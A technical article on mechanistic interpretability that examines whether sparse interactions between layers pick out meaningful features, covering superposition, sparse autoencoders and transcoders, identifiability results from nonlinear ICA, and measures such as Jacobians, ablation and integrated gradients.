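# Sparse interactions between layers as a criterion for meaningful features

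## Features, layers and the connections between them

Interaction sparsity is a proposed criterion for judging whether researchers have divided a neural network into the parts it really computes with. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe in understandable terms how a network turns its input into its output. Work in this field usually has two steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe these steps for their own team at the AI company Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers first find features, the building blocks of the computation. They then describe circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that consists of features and the connections between them and accounts for a particular behaviour.

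The usual test of a set of features requires that only a few be active on any one input. Interaction sparsity also requires that each feature affect, and depend on, only a few features in neighbouring layers. The open questions are whether this requirement picks out more meaningful features than the usual test does, and whether ordinary trained networks contain features that meet it.

### Layers and the residual stream

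A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list. Each number in a list is the activation of one neuron. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A list of *d* activations is also a vector in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons.

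Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each token position. Each layer then has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, adding to the vector at one position a weighted mix of material from that position and earlier ones. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, acts on each position separately: it expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the original size. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of a layer, in slightly fuller notation, as

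$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where *h* runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. At any point in the network, the vector at each position is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the attention and MLP steps before that point, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 adds to the stream can act directly on layer 20, without passing through the layers between. In a transformer, then, the features that interact directly need not lie in adjacent layers.

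### Neurons and superposition

Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons, the obvious candidates for features, because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks built with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but warned that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations that represents one variable the network uses, and this direction sometimes lines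 up with a single neuron. The activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by the current value of its feature.

A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a small example to show why a network can tolerate this interference. Two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means that the first is on, and a negative *h* means that the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on 5 percent of the time, independently, that happens on one input in 400, and the readout accounts for about 95 percent of the variance of each feature. A linear readout accounts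 for at most half. Three features fit into a plane similarly, at 120 degrees to one another. A ReLU readout recovers a feature exactly if it is the only one active, but if all three are equally active, they sum to zero and can't be distinguished from no active features.

Superposition therefore works for features that are rarely active together. This is the main reason people who want to undo it search for sparsely active features.

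Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may appear. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two perpendicular neuron axes, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The features are still perpendicular, and the reverse rotation restores the original without loss. The neurons are polysemantic in this case because the features don't line up with the neuron axes, not because there are too few dimensions to hold them.

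In late 2026, researchers openly disputed how much superposition real networks have. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early examples, and that architectural faults and weak tools had made Inception v1 look more tangled than it was. Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are taken separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons contributed two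 unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the MLP's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features.

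How sparse a model is in this sense depends on whether one measures the share of neurons it needs or the number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in one open model, and its loss (the error of its predictions) rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, as models got larger, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number matters more to anyone who hopes to follow the computation by hand.

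The idea that a feature is a direction has its own critics. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. One direction can evidently have several meanings, depending on how far one moves along it. The interaction criterion does not presuppose any particular view of what a feature is, so one can apply it to neurons, rotated axes or learned directions and compare how sparsely each set connects.

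### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The most common way of learning feature directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a wide network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version called TopK. For an activation vector *x* with *d* entries, the encoder computes *n* hidden values, with *n* usually much larger than *d*, and the decoder turns them back into an estimate of *x*:

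$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offset *b* to minimize the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² over a large body of text, without any concepts labeled in advance. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so *k* fixes how many units are active on each token. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and its column in the decoder matrix gives its direction. The full set of latents for one place in the network is called a dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

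Ameisen and colleagues call such units features, but a latent is better thought of as a candidate feature, since low reconstruction error and small *k* do not guarantee that the network itself uses the variable. Gao and colleagues note that with unlimited latents and *k* = 1, an autoencoder could assign a separate latent to every point in the activation space. It would reconstruct perfectly, with the greatest possible sparsity, but reveal no structure.

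A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that its sparse latents can stand in for the MLP's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

### Two kinds of sparsity

To ask whether features connect sparsely one needs a measure of connection, and the most common starting point is the Jacobian. This is the matrix of first derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs, at one particular input. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs:

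$$y_1 = 3x_1, \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 4)$$

The Jacobian has a row for each output and a column for each input. At the two points (*x*₁, *x*₂) = (1, 3) and (1, 1) it is

$$J(1,3) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(1,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top right entry is zero everywhere, because *y*₁ never depends on *x*₂. The bottom row is zero only at the second point, where the sum inside the ReLU is negative and small changes have no effect. A large change can still have an effect, as when raising *x*₂ from 1 to 3 raises *y*₂ from 0 to 3. Other measures, such as integrated gradients and edge ablation, are meant to capture such effects. Integrated gradients average the derivative along a path, while edge ablation removes connections and records how much the output changes.

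Suppose two layers have five features each, and on some input A2 and A4 are active in the first layer and B1 and B5 in the second. Activation sparsity is two out of five in each layer, whatever the connections between them. In one network, all 25 possible connections exist, and on this input both A2 and A4 affect both B1 and B5. In another, the only connections are from A2 to B1 and from A4 to B5. B1's activation has one possible cause in the second network. In the first, it has two causes on this input and potentially five across other inputs. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* for SAEs on either side of an MLP, where standard training makes the latents sparse but leaves the connections between them dense.

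At realistic sizes, activation sparsity already removes most connections on any one token. With 32,000 latents on each side of an MLP, there are about a billion pairs, but if at most *k* = 32 latents are active on each side, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs join active latents. Interaction sparsity concerns how many of those 1,024 have an appreciable effect. Across a whole model, there can still be too many connections between active latents to manage. Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders had about a hundred active latents at each token position, and their graphs had millions of edges even for short prompts. They prune each graph to the parts that most influence the output, but this often still leaves tens of thousands of edges.

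All of these counts are for single inputs, and a graph that is sparse on each input can be dense over all of them. In the five-feature example, if only two connections matter on each input but the two differ between inputs, all 25 connections can matter across as few as 13 inputs. A graph that is sparse over all inputs must also be sparse on each one, because a feature with only three connections in total has at most three on any input.

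Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of what a single input leaves open. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. English surnames might activate it too, on other texts, and there may be texts where the Polish surname feature is active and the later one is not. Their transcoders separate the two matters. The direct contribution of latent *i* in an earlier layer to latent *j* in a later one, at the same token, is

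$$z_i \times \big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where *z*ᵢ is the earlier latent's activation, *d*ᵢ its decoder direction and *e*ⱼ the encoder direction of the later latent. The first factor changes with the input. The second, called a virtual weight, is the same on every input.

Virtual weights give one graph for all inputs, but that graph can overstate how much latents interact. Many latents share a residual stream of limited width, so their directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that, as a result, two latents can have a large virtual weight between them even if they never interact on real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the latents they connect were never active together. So the graph can be dense even if the network uses few of its connections.

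So anyone who claims that features interact sparsely needs to state whether they mean on one input or across everything the network does. Sparsity on one input is enough to make a single output easier to explain. Reading a network the way one reads a computer program is a more ambitious hope, and it requires connections that stay few across everything the network does. Gao and colleagues mention the hypothesis behind both, which is that if a language model's underlying computations are sparse, its natural features may be sparse in their downstream effects as well as in their activations.

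## Why good features might be expected to connect sparsely

### Sparse connections make a network easier to read

The simplest reason to want features to connect sparsely is that people can't follow a computation with too many inputs. Farnik and colleagues compare a function in a computer program that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000, about the number of features in a typical dictionary. The second would be nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument had a clear name. They conclude that interpretable features are not enough and that finding sparse computation appears to be a prerequisite for interpretability.

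Sparse connections make a description easier for people to read. That is a good reason to look for sparsely connected features, but it isn't evidence that networks have them. If a network really combines thousands of variables at each step, a description with only five arguments per function will be readable but wrong. Anyone who finds a sparse description therefore has to check separately how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces.

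The number of arguments is also only a rough guide to how hard a function is to understand. The average of 32,000 numbers is easy to understand, while a function of five yes-or-no arguments may need a table of 32 arbitrary entries. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022), which studies how to recover hidden variables from data, gives the example of sunlight and shadows. The sun's rays are roughly parallel, so they all affect the angles of the shadows at one place in almost the same way. This mechanism is simple, but a search for sparse connections would miss it because each angle depends on an unlimited number of rays.

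Showing that sparse features are real as well as convenient requires some reason to think that networks compute sparsely. Zheng and colleagues point to gene regulation and other living systems, in which active interactions are often rather sparse. But a network that models text may organize its computation differently from the world the text describes.

### Free parameters and missing interactions

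*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. The more freedom the weights have to vary in this way, the more degenerate the network is. In the simplest case, *N*_free of a network's *N* parameters can vary without affecting the output, so the network effectively has only *N* − *N*_free parameters. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in such models, predicts that training favours degenerate solutions and that these generalize better. The prediction applies directly only at the lowest possible training loss, which real networks seldom reach.

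Weights that can vary without effect make a network harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for descriptions of the network that stay the same when these weights vary, and they expect such descriptions to have fewer interactions. For fully connected ReLU networks, they show how to remove one interaction for each free parameter in two situations.

In one of them, some activations in a layer are fixed combinations of others. Suppose that *f*₃ = *f*₁ + *f*₂ on every training input. A neuron in the next layer, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ on these three, then receives

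$$w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 = (w_1 + w_3)\,f_1 + (w_2 + w_3)\,f_2$$

Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the three weights leaves this sum unchanged, so each neuron in the next layer has one free parameter. Adding *w*₃ times that vector sets the third weight to zero and disconnects *f*₃ from the neuron. If the next layer has *d* neurons, this single dependence gives *d* free parameters, which can be used to remove *d* connections.

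The other situation involves synchronized neurons, which are ReLU neurons that are on for exactly the same training inputs. For a block of them, the ReLU multiplies every neuron's input by the same switch *r*(*x*), which is 1 when the block is on and 0 when it is off. Let the block have *s* neurons and, for simplicity, *s* inputs, with weights *W*. Because the switch is a single number, a matrix *C* that recombines the neurons into new features passes straight through it:

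$$f = r(x)\,W x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C f = r(x)\,C W x = r(x)\,x \quad \text{if } C = W^{-1}$$

Each new feature depends on one input instead of *s*, so *s*² − *s* connections have disappeared. The number of free parameters is also *s*² − *s*, because *C* has *s*² entries, but *s* of those degrees of freedom exist in every ReLU network, where one can always double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it. This step also keeps the zeros from the first step, since recombining the neurons can't reconnect an input that none of them uses. Bushnaq and colleagues apply both steps to each layer in turn, from input to output. The final graph has at least one missing interaction for every parameter freed in these ways.

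In the second step, Bushnaq and colleagues treat *C* as if it could pass through the ReLU. That holds if *C* has no negative entries, which is the condition they set when they count the freedoms, but the inverse of a weight matrix often has negative entries. In general, the new features have to keep the old shared switch, because applying a new ReLU to each of them would give different values. The switch still depends on all *s* inputs, so the connections are missing only as long as a change in the inputs doesn't flip it.

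The dependence and the synchrony must also be exact on the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect this of real networks and describe the procedure as poorly suited to practical use. They say their analysis of these freedoms extends to transformers, but they work out most of it only for fully connected networks.

Even where the theorem holds, the graph it produces may be far from sparse. For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons can have a million connections between them. If the activations in the first layer span only 900 dimensions, the first step removes 100 neurons and their 100,000 connections, but the other 900 stay as densely connected as before. If the neurons in the second layer form 500 synchronized pairs, the other step removes two connections per pair, or 0.1 percent of the original million. Leaving each neuron with only ten inputs would require removing 99 percent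 of the connections. Bushnaq and colleagues add a heuristic argument that networks made of separate modules are more degenerate, but the theorem doesn't establish how much freedom a trained network has.

It also doesn't determine which features are the right ones. In the example above, *f*₁ could be dropped instead of *f*₃, since *f*₁ = *f*₃ − *f*₂, and this would remove the same number of connections.

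### When sparse connections pick out the true variables

Whether the sparsest description is also the correct one is a question of identifiability. Suppose some hidden variables produce the data through an unknown function. They are identifiable if the data determine them, apart from harmless differences such as their order and scale. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden variables, called sources, from observed mixtures of them. When the mixing is nonlinear, independence alone isn't enough to identify the sources, because there are infinitely many other sets of independent variables that mix the true sources.

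Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be independent and follow the same bell curve, and let the observed variables be *x*₁ = *s*₁ and *x*₂ = *s*₂. Rotating the sources gives the pair (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so the true pair cannot be identified from any amount of data on *x*₁ and *x*₂. But the true sources need only two connections to produce the data, while the rotated pair needs four.

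Zheng and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They assume that the sources are independent, that the function from sources to data is smooth and invertible, and that its Jacobian varies enough across inputs. Their main condition, which they call structural sparsity, is that for each source there is a set of observed variables with only that source in common. If *x*₁ depends on *s*₁ and *s*₂, *x*₂ on *s*₂ and *s*₃, and *x*₃ on *s*₁ and *s*₃, the condition holds, because any two observed variables share exactly one source. A model then recovers every source, up to order and a separate invertible transformation of each, if it fits the data perfectly and has no more connections than the true function.

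A connection counts in this theorem if the Jacobian entry is nonzero on at least one input, so connections must be few across all inputs combined, not just on each one.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, use sparse connections over time. In their example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball, and the hidden variables are the positions of the objects. Each position depends on only a few earlier positions, and a remote control affects only the robot. They prove that a model recovers the hidden variables if it fits the data and its graph of these influences is as sparse as the true graph. If the true graph isn't distinctive enough, some variables stay mixed together, and the theory predicts which. One of its assumptions is that the hidden variables don't affect one another within a single time step.

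Interactions can also be judged by their complexity instead of their number. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) treat a concept as a group of hidden variables, and propose that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts do. For example, two variables that are simply added to produce an output don't change each other's effects, while two that are multiplied do. They express these grades of complexity as conditions on higher derivatives and prove, for the three lowest grades, that a model can recover the groups. Because the apparent complexity of an interaction depends on the coordinates, they have to assume that no linear change of coordinates within a group would make the group separable.

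Brady and colleagues trained an image model with one penalty on interactions between groups of hidden variables and another on the variables' capacity. They scored how well the groups separated the objects in a scene, and most of the improvement in this score came from the capacity penalty. On simple scenes with two to four objects, the score was 80.5 percent with neither penalty, 82.8 with the interaction penalty alone, 92.6 with the capacity penalty alone and 93.6 with both. On scenes where objects reflect one another, the interaction penalty alone lowered the score from 92.7 to 79.2 percent, and adding it to the capacity penalty made almost no difference.

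### What a language model would have to satisfy

A language model, as most researchers picture it, violates several of these assumptions. The most serious problem is the number of features. All three results require an invertible function from hidden variables to data, so there can be no more hidden variables than dimensions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) states the usual view that the residual stream holds vastly more concepts than it has dimensions. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) relaxes the original theorem, but in the opposite direction, to data with more observed variables than sources. The dispute over how much superposition networks have matters here too, because a network with less superposition comes closer to meeting this assumption.

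Independence is also a difficulty, because the features of a text occur together. Legal vocabulary comes with formal grammar, and what a writer has said constrains what comes next. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports rich contextual structure in the activations of language models, so successive tokens aren't independent samples either. Zheng and Zhang allow some sources to depend on one another if there is extra information, such as a label for each example's domain. Without further conditions, their result separates the dependent sources as a group from the rest, but not from one another.

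The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues usually does not apply to the layers of a network treated as time steps. It allows variables to depend on one another through the past, but requires each variable to have some randomness of its own once the past is known. A layer is usually a fixed function of the layer before it, so its variables have no such randomness.

Structural sparsity may also fail. It fails for a source whenever another source reaches every variable that the first one reaches, which seems likely to happen in language. For example, if a feature for French text affects everything that a feature for French legal text affects, the condition doesn't hold for the narrower feature. In the original theorem, a single failure removes the guarantee for all the sources. Zheng and Zhang obtained guarantees for the sources that do meet the condition, again using extra information.

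Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, applied a theorem of this family to Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They model each concept as a linear combination of a few concepts at earlier tokens and a few at the same token, plus noise. They chose a linear model because more general methods compute a Jacobian at every training step, and one such method ran out of memory beyond 200 variables. On artificial data with up to 1,024 variables, the recovered variables correlated at about 0.9 with the true ones. In the language model, the method linked a concept for "appeals" in legal texts to a later one for "affirmed". On standard tests of feature quality, its latents did about as well as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

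Their theorem needs an invertible function, so it covers the version with 768 concepts, which matches the model's width, but most of their examples come from a version with 3,072. The sparse relations are between tokens at one layer, so the experiments don't test connections between layers.

Another difference between these theorems and a neural network is that in Zheng and colleagues' setting, the observed variables, such as pixels, are given, and only the sources are unknown. Between two layers of a network, a researcher has to choose the features on both sides, and this freedom leads to the main objection to interaction sparsity.

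### Any single layer can be made to look sparse

Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$$

With *x*₁ and *x*₂ as the input features, both neurons depend on both features, so there are four connections. If we instead use *u*₁ = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *u*₂ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ as the input features, then *y*₁ = ReLU(*u*₁) and *y*₂ = ReLU(*u*₂), and each neuron depends on exactly one feature, although the network is unchanged. The same is possible for any layer of this form, because the total input to each neuron can always be taken as a feature. A sparse graph for one isolated layer is therefore no evidence that the features are meaningful.

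The trick moves the dense connections back one layer. Suppose that an earlier feature *h*₁ alone determines *x*₁, and *h*₂ alone determines *x*₂. The *x* features then have two connections in and four out. Each *u* feature depends on both *h*₁ and *h*₂, so the *u* features have four connections in and two out. The total is six in both cases, so counting both layers of connections removes the trick's advantage, but in this small case it doesn't show which features are better.

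Considering more neurons that use the features can settle the question. If we add two neurons elsewhere in the network, one that uses only *x*₁ and one that uses only *x*₂, each depends on both of the new features, because *x*₁ = (2*u*₁ − *u*₂)/3 and *x*₂ = (2*u*₂ − *u*₁)/3.

| Features | Connections from *h*₁ and *h*₂ | Connections to *y*₁ and *y*₂ | Connections to the added neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
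| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| *u*₁, *u*₂ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Many layers in a transformer read from the same residual stream, so a single set of features would have to connect sparsely to all of them. If each layer can have its own set of features, that constraint disappears, and each set can look sparse when considered separately.

Using the same features on both sides of a layer is not always enough. Without the ReLU, *W* multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. If the features on both sides are the sum and the difference of the two coordinates, each output feature depends on only one input feature. Lachapelle and colleagues use a similar construction to show that their model isn't identifiable without a sparsity requirement. They take a dense, symmetric matrix of the hidden variables' influences on each other over time and rotate it until each variable depends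 only on its own past. The rotated model fits the data equally well, but an outside action that used to affect one hidden variable may now affect all of them, so the density has again moved, this time from the connections between hidden variables to the connections from actions to hidden variables.

The ReLU restricts such rotations only where it switches neurons on and off separately. When only the first neuron in the example is on, the sum and the difference of the outputs each depend on both input features. When both neurons are on, the layer is linear, and the sum and the difference each depend on only one. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same freedom in synchronized neurons, which switch on and off together and so can be recombined without changing what the network does.

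Activation sparsity is another way to rule out the trick. Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are never negative and that each is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other. Then *u*₁ and *u*₂ are each active whenever either *x*₁ or *x*₂ is, which is on 9.75 percent of inputs. The new features have half as many connections to the neurons but are active almost twice as often. Farnik and colleagues rely on activation sparsity on both sides of the MLP, because they study one MLP at a time and can't use agreement with other layers.

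Sparse interactions are a meaningful test only if the choice of features is also constrained in some other way. For example, the same features might have to be used for connections to both the previous and next layers, or they might have to activate sparsely. Limiting the dictionary's size could also help, because a larger dictionary can split a feature into narrower ones that each have fewer connections.

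If activation sparsity alone determined the features, a second test would be less necessary. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives some support to that possibility. Earlier theory of nonlinear ICA had implied that a network's neurons recover the hidden variables only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, which could leave every neuron a mixture of variables. The paper proves that if the hidden variables are sparse and the neurons' activations can't be negative, individual neurons in the best possible code line up with individual variables.

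*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether training a sparse autoencoder repeatedly on the same data yields nearly the same dictionary and the same latent activations each time. The common TopK version does not, although changes to its architecture and training help a great deal. Limiting the number of active latents therefore still leaves more than one possible dictionary, and requiring sparse connections between layers could help choose among them.

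## Measuring how strongly one feature affects another

To compare two sets of features by how sparsely they connect, researchers need a number for each connection and a way to combine those numbers into a score for the whole graph. They use several measures, which can disagree even about a single neuron with two inputs:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2a - b)$$

At *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, *y* is 1.5. How strongly *a* affects *y* at this point depends on the definition of "effect".

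### Four measures of one interaction

Let *f*ⱼ be the activation of an earlier feature *j*, and let *F*ᵢ be the function that computes a later feature *i* from all the earlier features. The virtual weight is *V*ᵢⱼ = *e*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ, where *d*ⱼ is the direction the earlier feature writes and *e*ᵢ is the direction the later feature reads.

If *a* writes along (1, 0), *b* writes along (0, 1), and the neuron reads along (2, −1), the virtual weights are 2 for *a* and −1 for *b* on every input.

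The Jacobian entry is the derivative at the actual activations:

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial f_j}\bigg|_{f(x)}$$

In the example, it is 2 for *a* while the neuron is on and 0 while it is off. For two active latents on either side of an MLP, Farnik and colleagues derive the entry with the chain rule. In slightly different notation, it is

$$J_{ij}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big(e_i \cdot w^{\text{out}}_{\ell}\big)\; \phi'(h_\ell)\; \big(w^{\text{in}}_{\ell} \cdot d_j\big)$$

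where *ℓ* runs over the MLP's neurons, *w*ⁱⁿ and *w*ᵒᵘᵗ are a neuron's input and output weights, *h* is its total input and *φ*′ is the slope of the activation function there. Each neuron contributes the product of how strongly *j* drives it, how responsive it currently is and how strongly it drives *i*. Only the slope changes from input to input.

Integrated gradients average the derivative while all the earlier activations grow together from zero to their actual values, and multiply the average by the feature's activation:

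$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial f_j}\bigg|_{\alpha f(x)}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the sum inside the ReLU is 1.5*α*, which is positive all along the path. The derivative with respect to *a* is therefore always 2, and the attribution is 1 × 2 = 2.

Ablation sets the earlier feature to zero and records how much the later one falls:

$$\Delta_{ij}(x) = F_i\big(f(x)\big) - F_i\big(f(x)\ \text{with}\ f_j = 0\big)$$

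Removing *a* lowers the sum inside the ReLU by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, but *y* can't go below zero, so it falls by only 1.5.

| Input | *y* | Virtual weight of *a* | Jacobian entry | Integrated gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| *a* = 3, *b* = 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The virtual weight and the Jacobian entry give the effect per unit of *a*, while the other two measures also account for how active *a* is. This difference matters in real dictionaries. Farnik and colleagues show a pair of latents that are both active on tokens such as "didn", just before "'t". On one text, the Jacobian entry peaked at 0.40 and the earlier latent's activation peaked at 19.4. If both peaks fall on the same token, their product is 7.7, which is more than the later latent's own peak of 6.2.

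Ablation captures the large changes that a derivative can miss, but it can be slow. Ablating each connection between two layers of 1,000 features to measure its effect on the model's loss would take a million runs of the model. Integrated gradients require one backward pass (the computation that yields derivatives) for each later feature at each step along the path, or 10,000 passes for ten steps.

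### What integrated gradients guarantee

Economists first used integrated gradients to divide shared costs, and machine-learning researchers later used them to attribute a network's output to its inputs. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues for using them between hidden layers, starting from four standard requirements.

One requirement is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the value of the later feature. In the example, *a* gets 2 and *b* gets −0.5, which add up to 1.5, the value of *y*. Ablation isn't complete, because removing *a* lowers *y* by 1.5 and removing *b* raises it by 0.5, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to only 1. Another requirement, implementation invariance, is that the attributions depend only on the function computed. For example, replacing the neuron that computes *y* with two that each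 compute half of it doesn't change the attributions of *a* and *b*. The other two requirements are that a feature gets zero if the later feature doesn't depend on it, and that the attributions for a weighted sum of later features are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.

Many methods meet all four requirements, because one can add up the derivatives along other paths from zero to the actual activations. For example, if *b* first rises to 0.5 and then *a* rises to 1, *a* gets 1.5 and *b* gets nothing, and this division is also complete.

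Apollo Research adds a fifth requirement, consistency under a change of coordinates, to choose between the paths. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the activation vector (1, 0.5), the activation along the perpendicular axis is zero, so that axis should get no attribution. The path that raises *b* first gives it 0.6, because the path leaves the line through the activation vector and comes back. A straight path stays on that line and gives the perpendicular axis zero. Apollo Research sketches a proof that integrated gradients, which uses the straight path, is the only method that meets all five requirements. The fifth is particularly relevant to interaction sparsity, which compares different choices of axes for the same activations.

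One commenter on the post questioned the requirements, seeing no reason to care about derivatives near zero activation, far from where the network operates, and doubting that attributions need to be complete. Another replied that without some such limit on their total, the numbers can hardly be called attributions.

### The choice of baseline

The path has to start somewhere, and zero is only one option. With a general baseline *f*⁰, the formula becomes

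$$A_{ij}(x) = \big(f_j(x) - f^0_j\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial f_j}\bigg|_{f^0 + \alpha (f(x) - f^0)}\,d\alpha$$

and the attributions add up to the difference between the later feature's value and its value at the baseline. If the baseline in the example is 0.5 for both features, *a* gets 1 and *b* gets 0, because *b* is already at its baseline. If it is 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, the neuron is off for the first 40 percent of the path, and *a* gets 1.2. The baseline for one feature can therefore change another feature's attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a study of image classifiers, treats the baseline as a setting that the user must choose, and each choice carries its own assumptions.

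Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose the baseline. The average activation over the data is a natural candidate, but a layer's output at its average input usually differs from its average output, so the baselines of successive layers don't match. Zero has a similar problem when a layer has biases, which are constants added to the neurons' inputs. Take *y* = ReLU(*x* − 1) at *x* = 2. If the bias stays at −1 as *x* grows from 0 to 2, the neuron is off for the first half of the path, and *x* gets an attribution of 1. If the bias also grows from zero, the neuron is on throughout, and *x* gets 2 while the bias gets −1.

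Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, take the second option, treating each bias as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. This also simplifies the computation. A ReLU layer without separate biases has the same derivative all along a straight path from zero, so the attribution is simply the activation times the Jacobian entry:

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\,J_{ij}(x)$$

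They use this shortcut as an approximation for smoother activation functions too.

Arora and colleagues note that integrated gradients are noisy in deep models and take a lot of computation to estimate accurately. Their alternative, RelP, temporarily treats each nonlinear step as linear, for example by holding attention patterns fixed at their values on the current input. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their experiments. For paired sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", they use the second as the baseline for the first, so that the attributions measure only what depends on the difference in number.

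### From single inputs to one graph

For any single input, one can choose a feature that points in the direction of the activation vector. By the fifth requirement, this feature gets all the attribution, and every perpendicular direction gets none. The graph is then as sparse as possible, but each input would need its own feature. A member of the Apollo Research team gives this as a reason to average over many inputs, which reveals the directions that a network uses repeatedly.

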